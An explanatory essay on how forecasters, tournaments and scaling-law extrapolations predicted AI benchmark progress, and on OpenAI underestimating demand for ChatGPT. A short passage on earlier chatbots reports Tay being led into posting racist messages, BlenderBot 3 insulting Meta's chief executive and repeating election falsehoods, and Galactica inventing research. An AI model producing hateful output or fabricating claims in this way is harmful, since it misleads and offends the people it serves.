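Forecasters had a chance to adjust in the summer of 2022, when Hypermind took new predictions for June 2023. This time Steinhardt published his own predictions in July, after a one-hour exercise with his research group. *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* describes how the group looked up relevant results, made first guesses, discussed them and revised them. Steinhardt listed ways the MATH score might rise, such as larger models and better step-by-step reasoning, and estimated how much each might add.

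Steinhardt forecast both scores well. The best MATH score in June 2023 was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the best MMLU score was 86.4%, at the 66th. The MMLU figure is the one recorded under Metaculus' question *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset*. The MATH result was slightly lower than he expected, although *The AI Risk Spectrum* presents both results as further cases of underestimation. The Metaculus crowd did about as well as Steinhardt, or a little better. Two forecasts are a small sample, though, and while he allowed for larger models, he forgot that companies would also train them on more text.

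In the second round, the MATH result fell within the range Hypermind's forecasters gave, but they again missed badly on MMLU. In July 2022, their median MMLU forecast for June 2023 was 72.5%. Steinhardt pointed out at the time that combining two existing Google models would already give about 74.2%. The forecasters expected a year of research to produce a lower score than a laboratory could probably have reached by combining its published work.

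### The 2019 Metaculus questions

A larger set of forecasts gives a less dramatic picture. In 2019 the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI from Metaculus, with prizes, covering periods from six months to more than six years. By June 2023, 69 had clear answers. They fell into four groups:

- the best scores on benchmarks
- computing power, such as the performance that a dollar buys in a graphics chip
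- the number of papers posted in various branches of machine learning
- economic indicators, such as the stock-market value of technology companies.

Open Philanthropy (2023) tested for bias by finding the percentile of the crowd's forecast at which each true answer fell. If a crowd is well calibrated, those percentiles should be spread evenly from 0 to 100. Across all the questions, chance could explain the unevenness in the spread. Within individual categories, however, forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated both computing power and the number of papers. They also slightly overestimated the economic indicators, but chance could explain that difference.

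As in the 2016 survey of researchers, the forecasts were good overall but included errors in opposite directions. The analyst at Open Philanthropy doubted that these errors meant AI was improving quickly on tests while the world paid less attention to it than expected. The questions on computing power included a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and some of the fastest had no graphics chips. Counts of new papers over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on interest in AI. Most of the questions also came due before ChatGPT's release or very soon after, so the answers could hardly have reflected its effect on investors or research.

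The crowd's forecasts were not very informative. They earned an average logarithmic score of 0.701, against 2.17 for all numerical questions on Metaculus, and about three in ten did worse than a forecast spread evenly over the whole range. Questions that attracted more forecasters did not get better forecasts, and nearer dates were no easier to forecast than distant ones. In 2022, a paper that appeared the day before the deadline upset a sound forecast on MATH, but this was unusual among the largest errors.

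### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ended on 31 October 2022, thirty days before the launch of ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it to find out what experts and superforecasters thought about threats to humanity, and whether either group could persuade the other. It had 169 participants. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, while other accounts give 89 superforecasters and 80 experts.

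*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers then merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts, who debated and forecast again. On the numerical questions about AI, participants gave their 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles. The organisers promised prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. Because they could not wait until 2100 to reward forecasts for that year, they also paid bonuses for persuasive written arguments and for correctly predicting other participants' forecasts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

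By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports how much probability each group had given to the AI results that occurred. QuALITY tests reading comprehension on long passages, and the International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians.

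| Result | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Experts gave these results about two to four times as much probability as superforecasters did, but still put each one below 50%. The four failures are weaker evidence of poor forecasting than four independent failures would be, because better language models contributed to all four results.

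The superforecasters' first answers on MATH were even lower. Their initial 95th percentile for the best score in 2024 was only 55%, although Google's 50.3% came out at about the time many of them were answering. They raised their forecasts after taking in that result. But Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of argument hardly changed either group's forecasts of the long-run dangers. Forecasters seem to have been persuaded more by a published test score than by their colleagues' reasoning.

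Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and Forecasting Research Institute staff found both much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. Individual participants still did not beat two mechanical rules that required no knowledge of the subject, which were to assume that nothing would change and to extend the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

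The Forecasting Research Institute attributes the success of the simple rules partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. A rule can do well on those questions and badly on a benchmark where one paper reports a score seven times the previous best. The rules' success therefore does not mean that anyone could have foreseen the MATH and MMLU scores by extending a trend line.

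Participants underestimated progress in AI but overestimated progress in green technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both fields, so their forecasts were more accurate on AI and less accurate on green technology.

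### Why the forecasts were too low

Some forecasters may have anchored on the current score, meaning that they started from it and adjusted too little. One participant recalled that Hypermind displayed the current values, and suspected that this lowered the forecasts of people who knew little about the subject. The 72.5% forecast for MMLU fits that explanation well. The original MATH forecasts fit it less well, because someone anchored on 6.9% would probably not have predicted 52% four years later. The MATH forecasters expected a large improvement, but they expected nearly all of it to come after the first year.

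Reliance on base rates may also have misled the forecasters. Practised forecasters often begin by asking how frequently similar things have happened, which works well for questions such as whether a rare disaster will occur by 2024. For a new benchmark, the answer depends heavily on which cases count as similar. Yearly gains on established tests would have suggested a rise of a few points. But scores sometimes jump soon after researchers publish a hard test, because nobody has yet tried seriously to do well on it. On LAMBADA, where a program has to supply the last word of a passage, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. In mid-2021 researchers had apparently tried only GPT-2 and GPT-3 on MATH, in fairly simple ways, so the low scores were weak evidence of what a determined attempt could achieve. The forecasters probably went wrong mainly by choosing the wrong base rates and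 trusting them too much.

Weak incentives explain less of the forecasting error than one might expect. The Hypermind prizes were small once divided among dates and forecasters. XPT participants complained about the workload, and one spent about 90 minutes on one opening forecast. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute announcement noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. But Samotsvety's forecasters were paid a high hourly rate and their forecasts were also too low, while Steinhardt forecast well after an hour's discussion. The 2019 Metaculus questions offered prize money but got worse forecasts than the site's average question.

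The table of XPT results is the best evidence that superforecasters lacked knowledge of the field. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said this was possible in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), though he was explaining the superforecasters' low estimates of human extinction, not their benchmark forecasts. The experts may also have done better partly because they expected rapid technical change in general, which happened to be right for AI and wrong for hydrogen.

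Knowledge of AI was not enough to forecast its progress well in 2021. Steinhardt knew MATH as well as anyone and thought the forecasts were too bold. At least one person told his group that the dataset was pointless because its problems were far beyond what models could do. Based only on conversations, he suspected that the typical machine-learning researcher would have done worse than Hypermind's forecasters. The expert forecasts from 2022 made him more hopeful, and he thought that experts do better when they have to write down numbers and are rewarded for accuracy.

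By the autumn of 2022, some of the relevant information was secret. One person who took part in both the Hypermind contest and the XPT skipped the MMLU question because they already knew GPT-4's score, months before the public did. While the other participants were predicting how high models would score by 2024, a laboratory already had one that scored 86.4%. They could not have learned this through skill with probabilities, but they could have allowed for it by assuming that the best published score was somewhat out of date.

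### What nobody asked

Someone could have predicted every one of these scores correctly without predicting ChatGPT, because in the Hypermind contest, as in the surveys, a different program could have set each record. By June 2023, GPT-4 held the MMLU record and a further-trained version of it held the MATH record. No forecaster had been asked how likely one model was to lead on both.

The 2019 Metaculus questions covered the world outside the laboratory only through things like share prices. The XPT covered more of it, with questions on when AI would write a bestselling book, how large the labour force would be, and whether the public would think well of AI. But the organisers of the three tournaments never asked whether the public would be able to talk to a general-purpose model, or how many people would want to.

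It is hard to write a question about an AI's generality that a stranger can settle. Tournament questions have to be narrow and clear-cut, and *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* identifies this as a limit on what the method can teach about messier situations. In the post *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, one XPT participant described wanting a measure of how much of human thinking the most general-purpose AI could replace. The forecaster had the impression that this share had grown from under 1% a decade earlier to around 10% in 2022, but had tried and failed to find solid evidence for this. It would have been much easier to ask about the number of users. For example, a question on whether any chatbot would have 100 million users by the end of 2023 could be settled with a company's announcement or a decent estimate of its traffic.

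## Extrapolating from computing power, and who did it

Survey respondents and tournament forecasters relied mostly on judgment. A few people instead measured how much language models improved as laboratories spent more on training them, and assumed the improvement would continue. By 2020 the measurements were public and showed a remarkably regular pattern. They gave good reason to expect better models, but very little idea of what those models could do.

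### The scaling law

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models ranging from under a thousand parameters to 1.5 billion and measured how well each predicted text it had not seen. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The prediction error, or loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the token that actually came next, averaged over a long text, so a model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

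Given plenty of text and a model of the best size for the budget, the loss followed a simple formula:

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

Here C is the training compute, the amount of calculation used to train the model, and C₀ is a constant that depends on details such as how the text is cut into tokens. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.050, or 0.89, which is a drop of 11%. At a loss of 3.0, the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 5%. With ten times the compute, the loss falls to 2.67 and the probability rises to about 7%. Halving the loss takes about a million times the compute (2^20).

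Although these returns look poor, people were impressed that the formula held while compute grew a hundred-million-fold, and that the design of the model hardly mattered. Networks with many narrow layers had nearly the same loss as networks of the same size with fewer, wider layers. A company could therefore work out in advance how much a larger computing budget would reduce the loss. GPT-3, which came out four months later, was over a hundred times larger than any model in the study, and its loss was close to the formula's prediction.

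Kaplan and colleagues knew that the curve had to flatten eventually. Later versions of the law add a floor below which the loss cannot fall, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the formula as a fit to the range that researchers have measured, not a universal theorem. Kaplan and colleagues also wrongly advised putting most of any extra compute into larger models and little into more text. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla outperformed the company's earlier model, Gopher, using about the same compute but a quarter of the parameters and far more text. Chinchilla scored the 68% on MMLU that Hypermind's forecasters had thought very unlikely.

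### From lower error to new abilities

Forecasters could not tell from a falling loss which tasks would become possible. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) gave the example of three-digit addition. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of the sums right, the 13-billion version got 8%, and the 175-billion version got 80%. The loss fell smoothly throughout. It is an average over every kind of text, and three-digit sums are a tiny part of that, so a model can go from failing at them to doing them well without visibly changing the average. The paper compared this to the weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than a particular day.

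They also shared Tamkin and colleagues' worry about models that accept any input. The company behind AI Dungeon, a fantasy game, had adapted GPT-3 for role-playing. Although that was the game's only stated purpose, it had most of the abilities of a general-purpose model, and players found that they could get it to discuss anything.

Ganguli and colleagues, who worked at the AI company Anthropic, wrote partly for policymakers. They argued that large models attract investment because their loss is predictable, while the consequences are hard to foresee because their abilities are unpredictable. Their paper was probably the clearest warning policymakers had before ChatGPT, but it appeared in February 2022, ten months after the European Commission proposed its AI law.

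That June, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of similar cases. They called an ability "emergent" if larger models had it and smaller ones did not, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On one test, which asked whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its developers suspected that its design was at fault. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters and the same basic design, then beat chance comfortably, which showed that the failure of smaller models was poor evidence that a larger one would fail too.

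In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the sudden jumps came mostly from how researchers kept score. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer, and a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. It gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵:

- If p is 50%, it gets 3% of the sums right.
- If p is 80%, it gets 33% right.
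- If p is 95%, it gets 77% right.

Steady improvement at getting individual digits right looks like a sudden leap when only a fully correct answer counts. When Schaeffer and colleagues scored the GPT-3 family's arithmetic answers by the number of wrong digits instead, the improvement was smooth. With many more test questions, they found that even the smallest models did slightly better than chance. On BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing.

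Changing the score doesn't remove every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that performance on MMLU still rose sharply once a model's loss fell below a certain point, even when measured by the probability given to the correct answer. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models hundreds of times on addition, changing only the random starting point. At some sizes the models split into those that learned to add longer numbers than they had practised on and those that did not, and the split remained when the researchers used a continuous score. Larger models succeeded more often. Laboratories usually train one model of each size, so a published jump may be partly due to luck.

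The two camps may disagree less than they seem to. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes a hypothesis that a model learns each small skill abruptly, and that thousands of these steps add up to a smooth loss curve. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all.

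Knowing who was right would not have helped a forecaster much in 2021. If Schaeffer and colleagues were right, a careful person could have foreseen GPT-3's arithmetic by tracking wrong digits in smaller models' answers, but only after thinking to test arithmetic. And people who ask for a sum want every digit right, so the model becomes useful to them quite suddenly, whatever causes the jump on the chart.

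Even with better data, the link from loss to particular tasks has stayed weak. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance on only 18 of them improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the rest it jumped, fluctuated, got worse or showed no trend. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traced a particular difficulty in predicting multiple-choice scores to the wrong options. A larger model may give more probability to the right answer and still get the question wrong, because it gives even more to one of the others. To predict the score, a forecaster therefore has to predict the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the right one.

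### How the MATH extrapolation failed

The MATH benchmark, whose 2022 result so surprised the tournament forecasters, came with an extrapolation of its own. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, tested GPT-2 models of several sizes after extra training on mathematics exercises. The smallest, with 0.1 billion parameters, scored 5.4%, and the largest, with 1.5 billion, scored 6.9%. Fifteen times the size had bought 1.5 percentage points, or about 1.3 points for each tenfold increase. At that rate, getting from 6.9% to 40% takes 26 more tenfold increases. That means a model with about 10^35 parameters, which is the figure Hendrycks and colleagues published and rightly called impractical. (A doctoral student in computer science who did not much like mathematics scored 40%.)

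"Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" concluded that large gains on the MATH benchmark would need new algorithms. It expected larger models to solve most other text benchmarks fairly soon, but MATH seemed to be the exception.

Fifteen months later, Google's Minerva scored 50.3% with 540 billion parameters. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, started from PaLM and trained it further on 38.5 billion tokens of scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics, with the formulas kept intact. Before each test question they showed the model four solved problems, and it wrote out its working before giving an answer. They had the largest model attempt every question 64 times and took the most common answer. This works because there are many ways to get a problem wrong, so wrong answers are less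 likely to match each other than correct ones.

Lewkowycz and colleagues did the same with two smaller versions of PaLM, which makes it possible to separate the ingredients.

| Parameters | PaLM alone | With mathematical training | With mathematical training and voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

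Making the model more than sixty times larger, with no other change, added only 7.3 points (first column). Extending Hendrycks and colleagues' trend line to 540 billion parameters gives about 10%, so their extrapolation of size was roughly right, as far as one can compare models trained so differently. In the bottom row, the mathematical text added 24.8 points and the voting another 16.7.

But scale helped far more when a model also had the other two ingredients. In the last column, the same increase in size adds 24.9 points. Scale therefore accounts for about a seventh of Minerva's success if it is counted first, or about half if it is counted last. No single number is correct, because the ingredients multiplied each other's effects.

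An experiment on one small model could not reveal that writing out the steps would help a larger one. In 2021, when Hendrycks and colleagues had their largest GPT-2 model write out its working, its score fell from 6.9% to 5.3%, apparently because early mistakes led to errors in later steps. Wei and colleagues later found that the same technique starts to help only in models of around 100 billion parameters.

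Hendrycks and colleagues' claim that size alone would not be enough has held up, and one could call voting over written-out solutions a new algorithm. They had even found the most important ingredient, since their mathematics exercises had helped a model about as much as making it 130 times larger. Their mistake was to expect that the missing ideas would be breakthroughs, and so presumably slow to arrive. The ideas turned out to be simple, and a well-funded team could combine them in months. Anyone could also have measured part of the progress with a public model. Lewkowycz and colleagues ran OpenAI's latest one on MATH under the same conditions, and it scored 19.1%, nearly three times the published record.

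Lewkowycz and colleagues checked whether Minerva had already seen the answers. They searched the training text for a hundred of the test questions and found none. They also changed the wording or the numbers in twenty problems that a smaller version had solved, and the smaller version did about as well on the altered problems.

### What a training run would cost

Extrapolating from compute also requires forecasting how much of it companies will buy. XPT participants did this badly. Both superforecasters and experts expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost only about $100 million to $180 million, according to Planned Obsolescence. Discussion moved the experts, the better-informed group, in the wrong direction. They had started much higher than the superforecasters and then came down, while the superforecasters rose slightly, according to a reader who checked the tournament's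 own report.

Each reason given for a low forecast was fairly sensible. The most expensive training runs had stayed at around $10 million for some years, and $100 million seemed a lot. The participants thought cheaper chips and better algorithms would offset the growth in model size, and that a shortage of good text would keep models small. Some pointed out that technology companies were cutting costs. But a company may decide to spend more when each dollar buys a better model, and these arguments don't account for that.

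OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, though his figure may include more than the final training run. The model finished training in August 2022, so a run costing as much as the low end of the forecast for 2030 had probably taken place before the tournament closed. For 2025, the research group Epoch AI put the cost of Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about $490 million. Companies seldom publish such costs, and outside estimates depend on whether they count the full price of the chips or only the share of the chips' life used by the run. There is no firm figure for 2026, but Epoch AI found in 2024 that the cost of the largest runs had grown about 2.4 times a year since 2016. A year of growth at that rate from Grok 4's cost gives about $1.2 billion, several times the XPT forecast for 2030.

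In her 2023 Planned Obsolescence post, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the largest training run would probably cost more than $1 billion by 2025. If Grok 4 was typical of that year's most expensive runs, this was about double the actual figure. It was still a much better forecast than the XPT's, and Cotra had been assuming something similar since 2020.

### The people who expected it

To predict chatbots from the scaling law, forecasters also needed a reason to think that a lower loss would produce useful abilities. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous independent writer, gave one in the essay "The Scaling Hypothesis" in May 2020, days after the GPT-3 paper. Gwern argued that a model trained to predict text first learns easy patterns, such as spelling and grammar. Its remaining errors then come from harder things, such as facts and eventually some reasoning, so it has to learn those to reduce its loss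 further. Since the loss was still falling steadily and GPT-3 had already learned many tasks this way, Gwern concluded that much larger models of the same kind would probably do much more.

This was right about the direction and, as far as anyone can tell, the reason. Two years later most language researchers still rejected the strong version of the idea. But the essay is hard to score because it contained no probabilities and few dates. It was also about research, not what the public would do with the results. Gwern also doubted that OpenAI's rivals believed in scale enough to follow, and described Google's main AI group as too practical for such an expensive bet. By April 2022 Google and DeepMind had both announced models larger than GPT-3.

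Later in 2020, Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, made a more formal forecast in a long draft report on what she called biological anchors. She estimated when someone could afford to train "transformative" AI, which would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She used estimates of how much computation the human brain does to guess the size of the model and the compute needed to train it. Other anchors ranged from the computation a brain does as a child grows up to the computation all nervous systems did over the course of evolution. She then projected the price of compute, the efficiency of algorithms and companies' willingness to spend, and from these estimated the year when the budget would cover the training. Her median estimate was about 2050.

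She predicted that the largest training run in 2025 would cost $1 billion, which was roughly right. Her forecast for algorithms was less accurate. She assumed that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance would halve every two to three years, while Epoch AI later estimated about eight months for language models. Over five years, halving every two and a half years cuts the compute needed by a factor of 4, and halving every eight months cuts it by a factor of about 180. Only one proper study of the question existed when she wrote, and she rounded its estimate towards slower progress. In August 2022, before ChatGPT, she moved her median to about 2040. The report deserves credit for taking compute seriously when few people did, but it did not forecast chatbots, and many forecasters now think that 2040 was still too late.

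The nearest thing to a forecast of ChatGPT is "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year story that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on AI risk, posted in August 2021. In the story's 2022, several companies have large models further trained to answer questions or hold a conversation. People find the chatbots fun and will pay for them, but they are erratic, intellectuals consider them shallow, and nobody uses them for anything very important. In 2023, the largest models cost hundreds of millions of dollars and the hype is enormous.

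Kokotajlo wrote that remarkable description fifteen months before the launch. His mistakes were mostly about how fast AI would progress and how people would use it. He expected AI to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, as well as human experts in 2025, but Meta's Cicero ranked among the top tenth of players in an online league in November 2022. He thought the age of the AI assistant would begin only in 2026, though he had a more independent kind of assistant in mind. By then, people had been using chatbots for homework, programming and office work for over three years. He also wrote at length about AI propaganda and censorship dividing the internet into hostile territories, which has happened much less than he imagined.

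The Stanford report on foundation models, also from August 2021, made the fewest predictions of the four and was the most useful to a lawmaker. Bommasani and colleagues wrote of these models' "impending widespread deployment" and warned that nobody clearly understood when they failed or "what they are even capable of". They also pointed out that products built on the same model all inherit its defects, which comes close to explaining why the law would need a new category. They were less accurate about how the models would reach people. They chose the word "foundation" partly because they saw such a model as incomplete until others adapted it into products. With ChatGPT, the model's developer offered it directly to the public.

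### Foresight or luck

These four works are famous now because of what happened later, so they are a biased sample of the predictions people made. If fifty people had published bold predictions about AI in 2020, each with a one-in-twenty chance of being right by accident, there would be a 92% chance that at least one of them was right. Bold predictions about AI have often failed. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because machines would obviously read scans better within five years, but hospitals went on hiring radiologists.

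Luck still seems an incomplete explanation. Gwern and Cotra published their reasoning, so readers can check it, and things largely happened for the reasons they gave. Kokotajlo made dozens of specific predictions and got far more of them right than someone guessing at random would have. But the three did not work independently. They wrote for the same online community, relied on the same scaling results and discussed each other's work, so their agreement is closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

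A fair test would choose the forecasters first and score all of them afterwards, including those since forgotten. No one set up such a test in 2020. One is possible for the forecasts Kokotajlo's group has made since, because people were paying attention before the results came in. An official reading these essays in 2021 had no such record to consult, and no strong reason to trust a pseudonymous blogger over a Berkeley paper's figure of 10^35 parameters. But the official could have checked the evidence behind the essays. The scaling law was public, GPT-3's results had come close to what it predicted, and companies had an obvious reason to build the next model.

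## The launch of ChatGPT and the missing forecasts of use

The scaling law and the essays built on it were about what a language model could do, not how many people would want to use one. OpenAI's own staff badly misjudged that demand in 2022, even though they had the model, test users and two years of customers' requests. A lack of information therefore explains their mistake less well than it explains the errors about test scores.

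### What earlier chatbots had taught

By 2022 most people knew chatbots from customer service. A bank or an airline wrote a list of likely questions with an answer to each, and a program matched whatever the customer typed to the closest question. Customers whose problem wasn't on the list got an irrelevant answer or gave up and called.

Chatbots that would talk about anything had a worse record. Microsoft put one called Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after users got it to post racist messages. In August 2022 Meta opened BlenderBot 3 to the American public, and reporters soon got it to insult the company's chief executive and repeat false claims about the 2020 election. In mid-November Meta released Galactica, a model trained on scientific papers, and took it down three days later because it invented research. OpenAI had shown a chatbot at a Microsoft conference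 earlier that year and attracted almost no interest, according to The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024).

Google and its sister company DeepMind were more cautious. DeepMind had used human feedback to train a chatbot called Sparrow but judged it too risky to release, and Google let people try its LaMDA model only in a test environment, as The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* reported at the launch. Outsiders who judged chatbots by the publicly available ones saw mostly failures, partly because companies with reputations to lose were withholding theirs.

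### A "low-key research preview"

ChatGPT began as a way to improve OpenAI's models. The company was already training them on people's ratings, and conversations supply a steady stream of reactions to learn from, as Kahn (2023) explained in *The inside story of ChatGPT*. A team started building the chatbot in early 2022. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that when it was ready, test users were lukewarm because they weren't sure what to talk to it about. OpenAI turned to chatbots for particular professions, but it lacked the data to train them, and they failed to catch on inside the company. In November it went back to the general chatbot, though Brockman later said, in an interview that Willison quotes, that "none of us were that enamored by it."

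Other staff remember the test more favorably. In Heaven's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (2023), co-founder John Schulman and researcher Liam Fedus both said that testers had liked the product. Figures reported by The Verge fit both accounts. The team gave a prototype to about 50 friends and relatives, and Fedus recalled that roughly 10% of them used it every day. Two of those people talked to it for 12 to 16 hours a day.

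Ten per cent of the 50 testers is five people. Even in a fair sample of the public, that result would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 22%. The sample wasn't fair, because the testers knew the team and Nick Turley, the head of product, was emailing each of them daily. In any case, the test could only measure whether people kept using a chatbot that a friend had given them, so it couldn't show how many strangers would try it.

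The team also argued about what to release and when. Some wanted a narrower tool for meetings, writing or programming, and some wanted to wait for GPT-4, which was already in development. Others worried that a competitor would launch first. Schulman argued for a general chatbot and an early release, and Altman agreed with him about the timing. In mid-November, the company decided to launch on November 30. Business Insider's *OpenAI's president had no idea ChatGPT would be such a hit* (2023) recounts that the interface came from a demonstration OpenAI had built for Bill Gates, and that the name had until recently been "Chat with GPT-3.5".

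### What the staff expected

The day before the launch, Brockman told staff to expect "no more than one tweet thread with 5k likes". Turley thought the chatbot would last about a month. He told the journalist Witt that it was a demonstration, which the company would use to learn what to build and then shut down. Schulman expected it to gain a following, but not a mainstream one.

In a poll on OpenAI's internal Slack, most staff guessed that ChatGPT would get between 10,000 and 50,000 users. When someone suggested a million, colleagues called it wildly optimistic, according to The Verge. In The Atlantic's account of the staff betting pool, which Willison (2023) quotes, nobody guessed more than 100,000.

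Some accounts of the launch give 100,000 as the number of users that OpenAI's servers could handle. The Atlantic clearly describes it as a guess, though the company may well have prepared for the same number. The guess of one million is harder to reconcile. Perhaps the poll and the betting pool were separate, or someone mentioned a million without betting on it. The accounts agree that nearly everyone guessed 100,000 or fewer.

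These accounts all rely on people's memories, and a company loses nothing by saying its hit was an accident. But OpenAI also behaved as if it expected little. It launched with little publicity in the week after Thanksgiving, and users in Japan overloaded its servers within hours. Turley said he would never have released it just before a holiday if he had known it would be a big deal.

### How many people came

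The figure of a million users in five days comes from tweets by OpenAI's executives. *How popular is ChatGPT?* (Korzekwa, 2023) found no strong reason to doubt it, but noted that it was an imprecise statement from someone with a product to promote. If the figure is right, first-week use was ten times the highest bet in the pool and at least twenty times most of the guesses on Slack. Altman said in January that he would have expected "one order of magnitude less of everything", which would have meant 100,000 users.

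The more famous figure, 100 million users in two months, is an estimate by the Swiss bank UBS for January 2023. Reuters' *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023) spread it worldwide. UBS relied partly on data from Similarweb, a company that estimates web traffic, which put ChatGPT's average at 13 million different visitors a day. Converting daily visitors to monthly users requires knowing how often people came back. Over 31 days, 13 million a day adds up to 403 million, counting each person once for every day they visited. That total could represent 100 million people who each came on about four days, or only about 31 million who each came on thirteen.

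*How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, a *New York Times* article, reported a lower number, more than 30 million users after two months, and about five million visits a day. Its sources were two people with knowledge of the company's figures. In a post on the article, Willison called this much more reliable than the UBS estimate, which used traffic data that Similarweb infers partly from browser extensions. That seems right. The 13 million daily visitors behind the UBS estimate can't have made only five million visits, so the error in that estimate probably starts with the traffic data. "More than 30 million" is the safer figure for the end of January.

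Even if ChatGPT reached 100 million users in 61 days, as UBS estimated, that was not a record. UBS had said only that its analysts could not recall a faster rise, but journalists reported this as a record. Korzekwa found that the mobile game Pokémon GO reached 100 million downloads in 27 days in 2016, while Instagram took 854 days to reach the same number. But Pokémon GO had months of publicity before its release, and Korzekwa found no news article that mentioned ChatGPT before it came out.

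Most users stayed, which is perhaps more surprising than how fast they came. *How People Use ChatGPT*, by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, reports that about 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*.

OpenAI kept underestimating ChatGPT after the launch. Documents that Kahn saw in January 2023 projected revenue of $200 million for that year and more than $1 billion for 2024, with ChatGPT drawing in the customers. In December 2024 The Verge described ChatGPT as a $4 billion business. OpenAI already knew how many people were using the chatbot when it made the projections, but its figure for 2024 was still too low by a factor of up to four.

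### How much of the surprise was technical

Schulman told Heaven that on standard benchmarks ChatGPT did not differ substantially from the models OpenAI was already selling. In the same week, OpenAI also gave developers a new text model, davinci-003, which few people outside the industry noticed. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI had trained this model with human feedback too.

For ordinary people, though, much had changed since 2020. InstructGPT already followed plain requests, which the original GPT-3 often mishandled, but it was offered on a page meant for developers, who paid by the amount of text. It treated each request as new unless the user included the earlier exchange. ChatGPT was free, opened with an empty text box, and kept track of the conversation, so a person who got a bad answer could complain and get a new one. Schulman thought this back-and-forth was a large part of how users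 got what they wanted.

The model's manner had also changed. In its launch post, OpenAI compared how InstructGPT and ChatGPT answered a request to tell the user about Christopher Columbus coming to the United States in 2015. InstructGPT accepted the premise and wrote that Columbus was very excited to be there. ChatGPT pointed out that Columbus had died in 1506 but offered to imagine the visit anyway. Fedus said that adding conversations to the training data had helped a lot. Anyone who has used both models would notice this kind of difference, but a benchmark of exam questions would hardly measure it.

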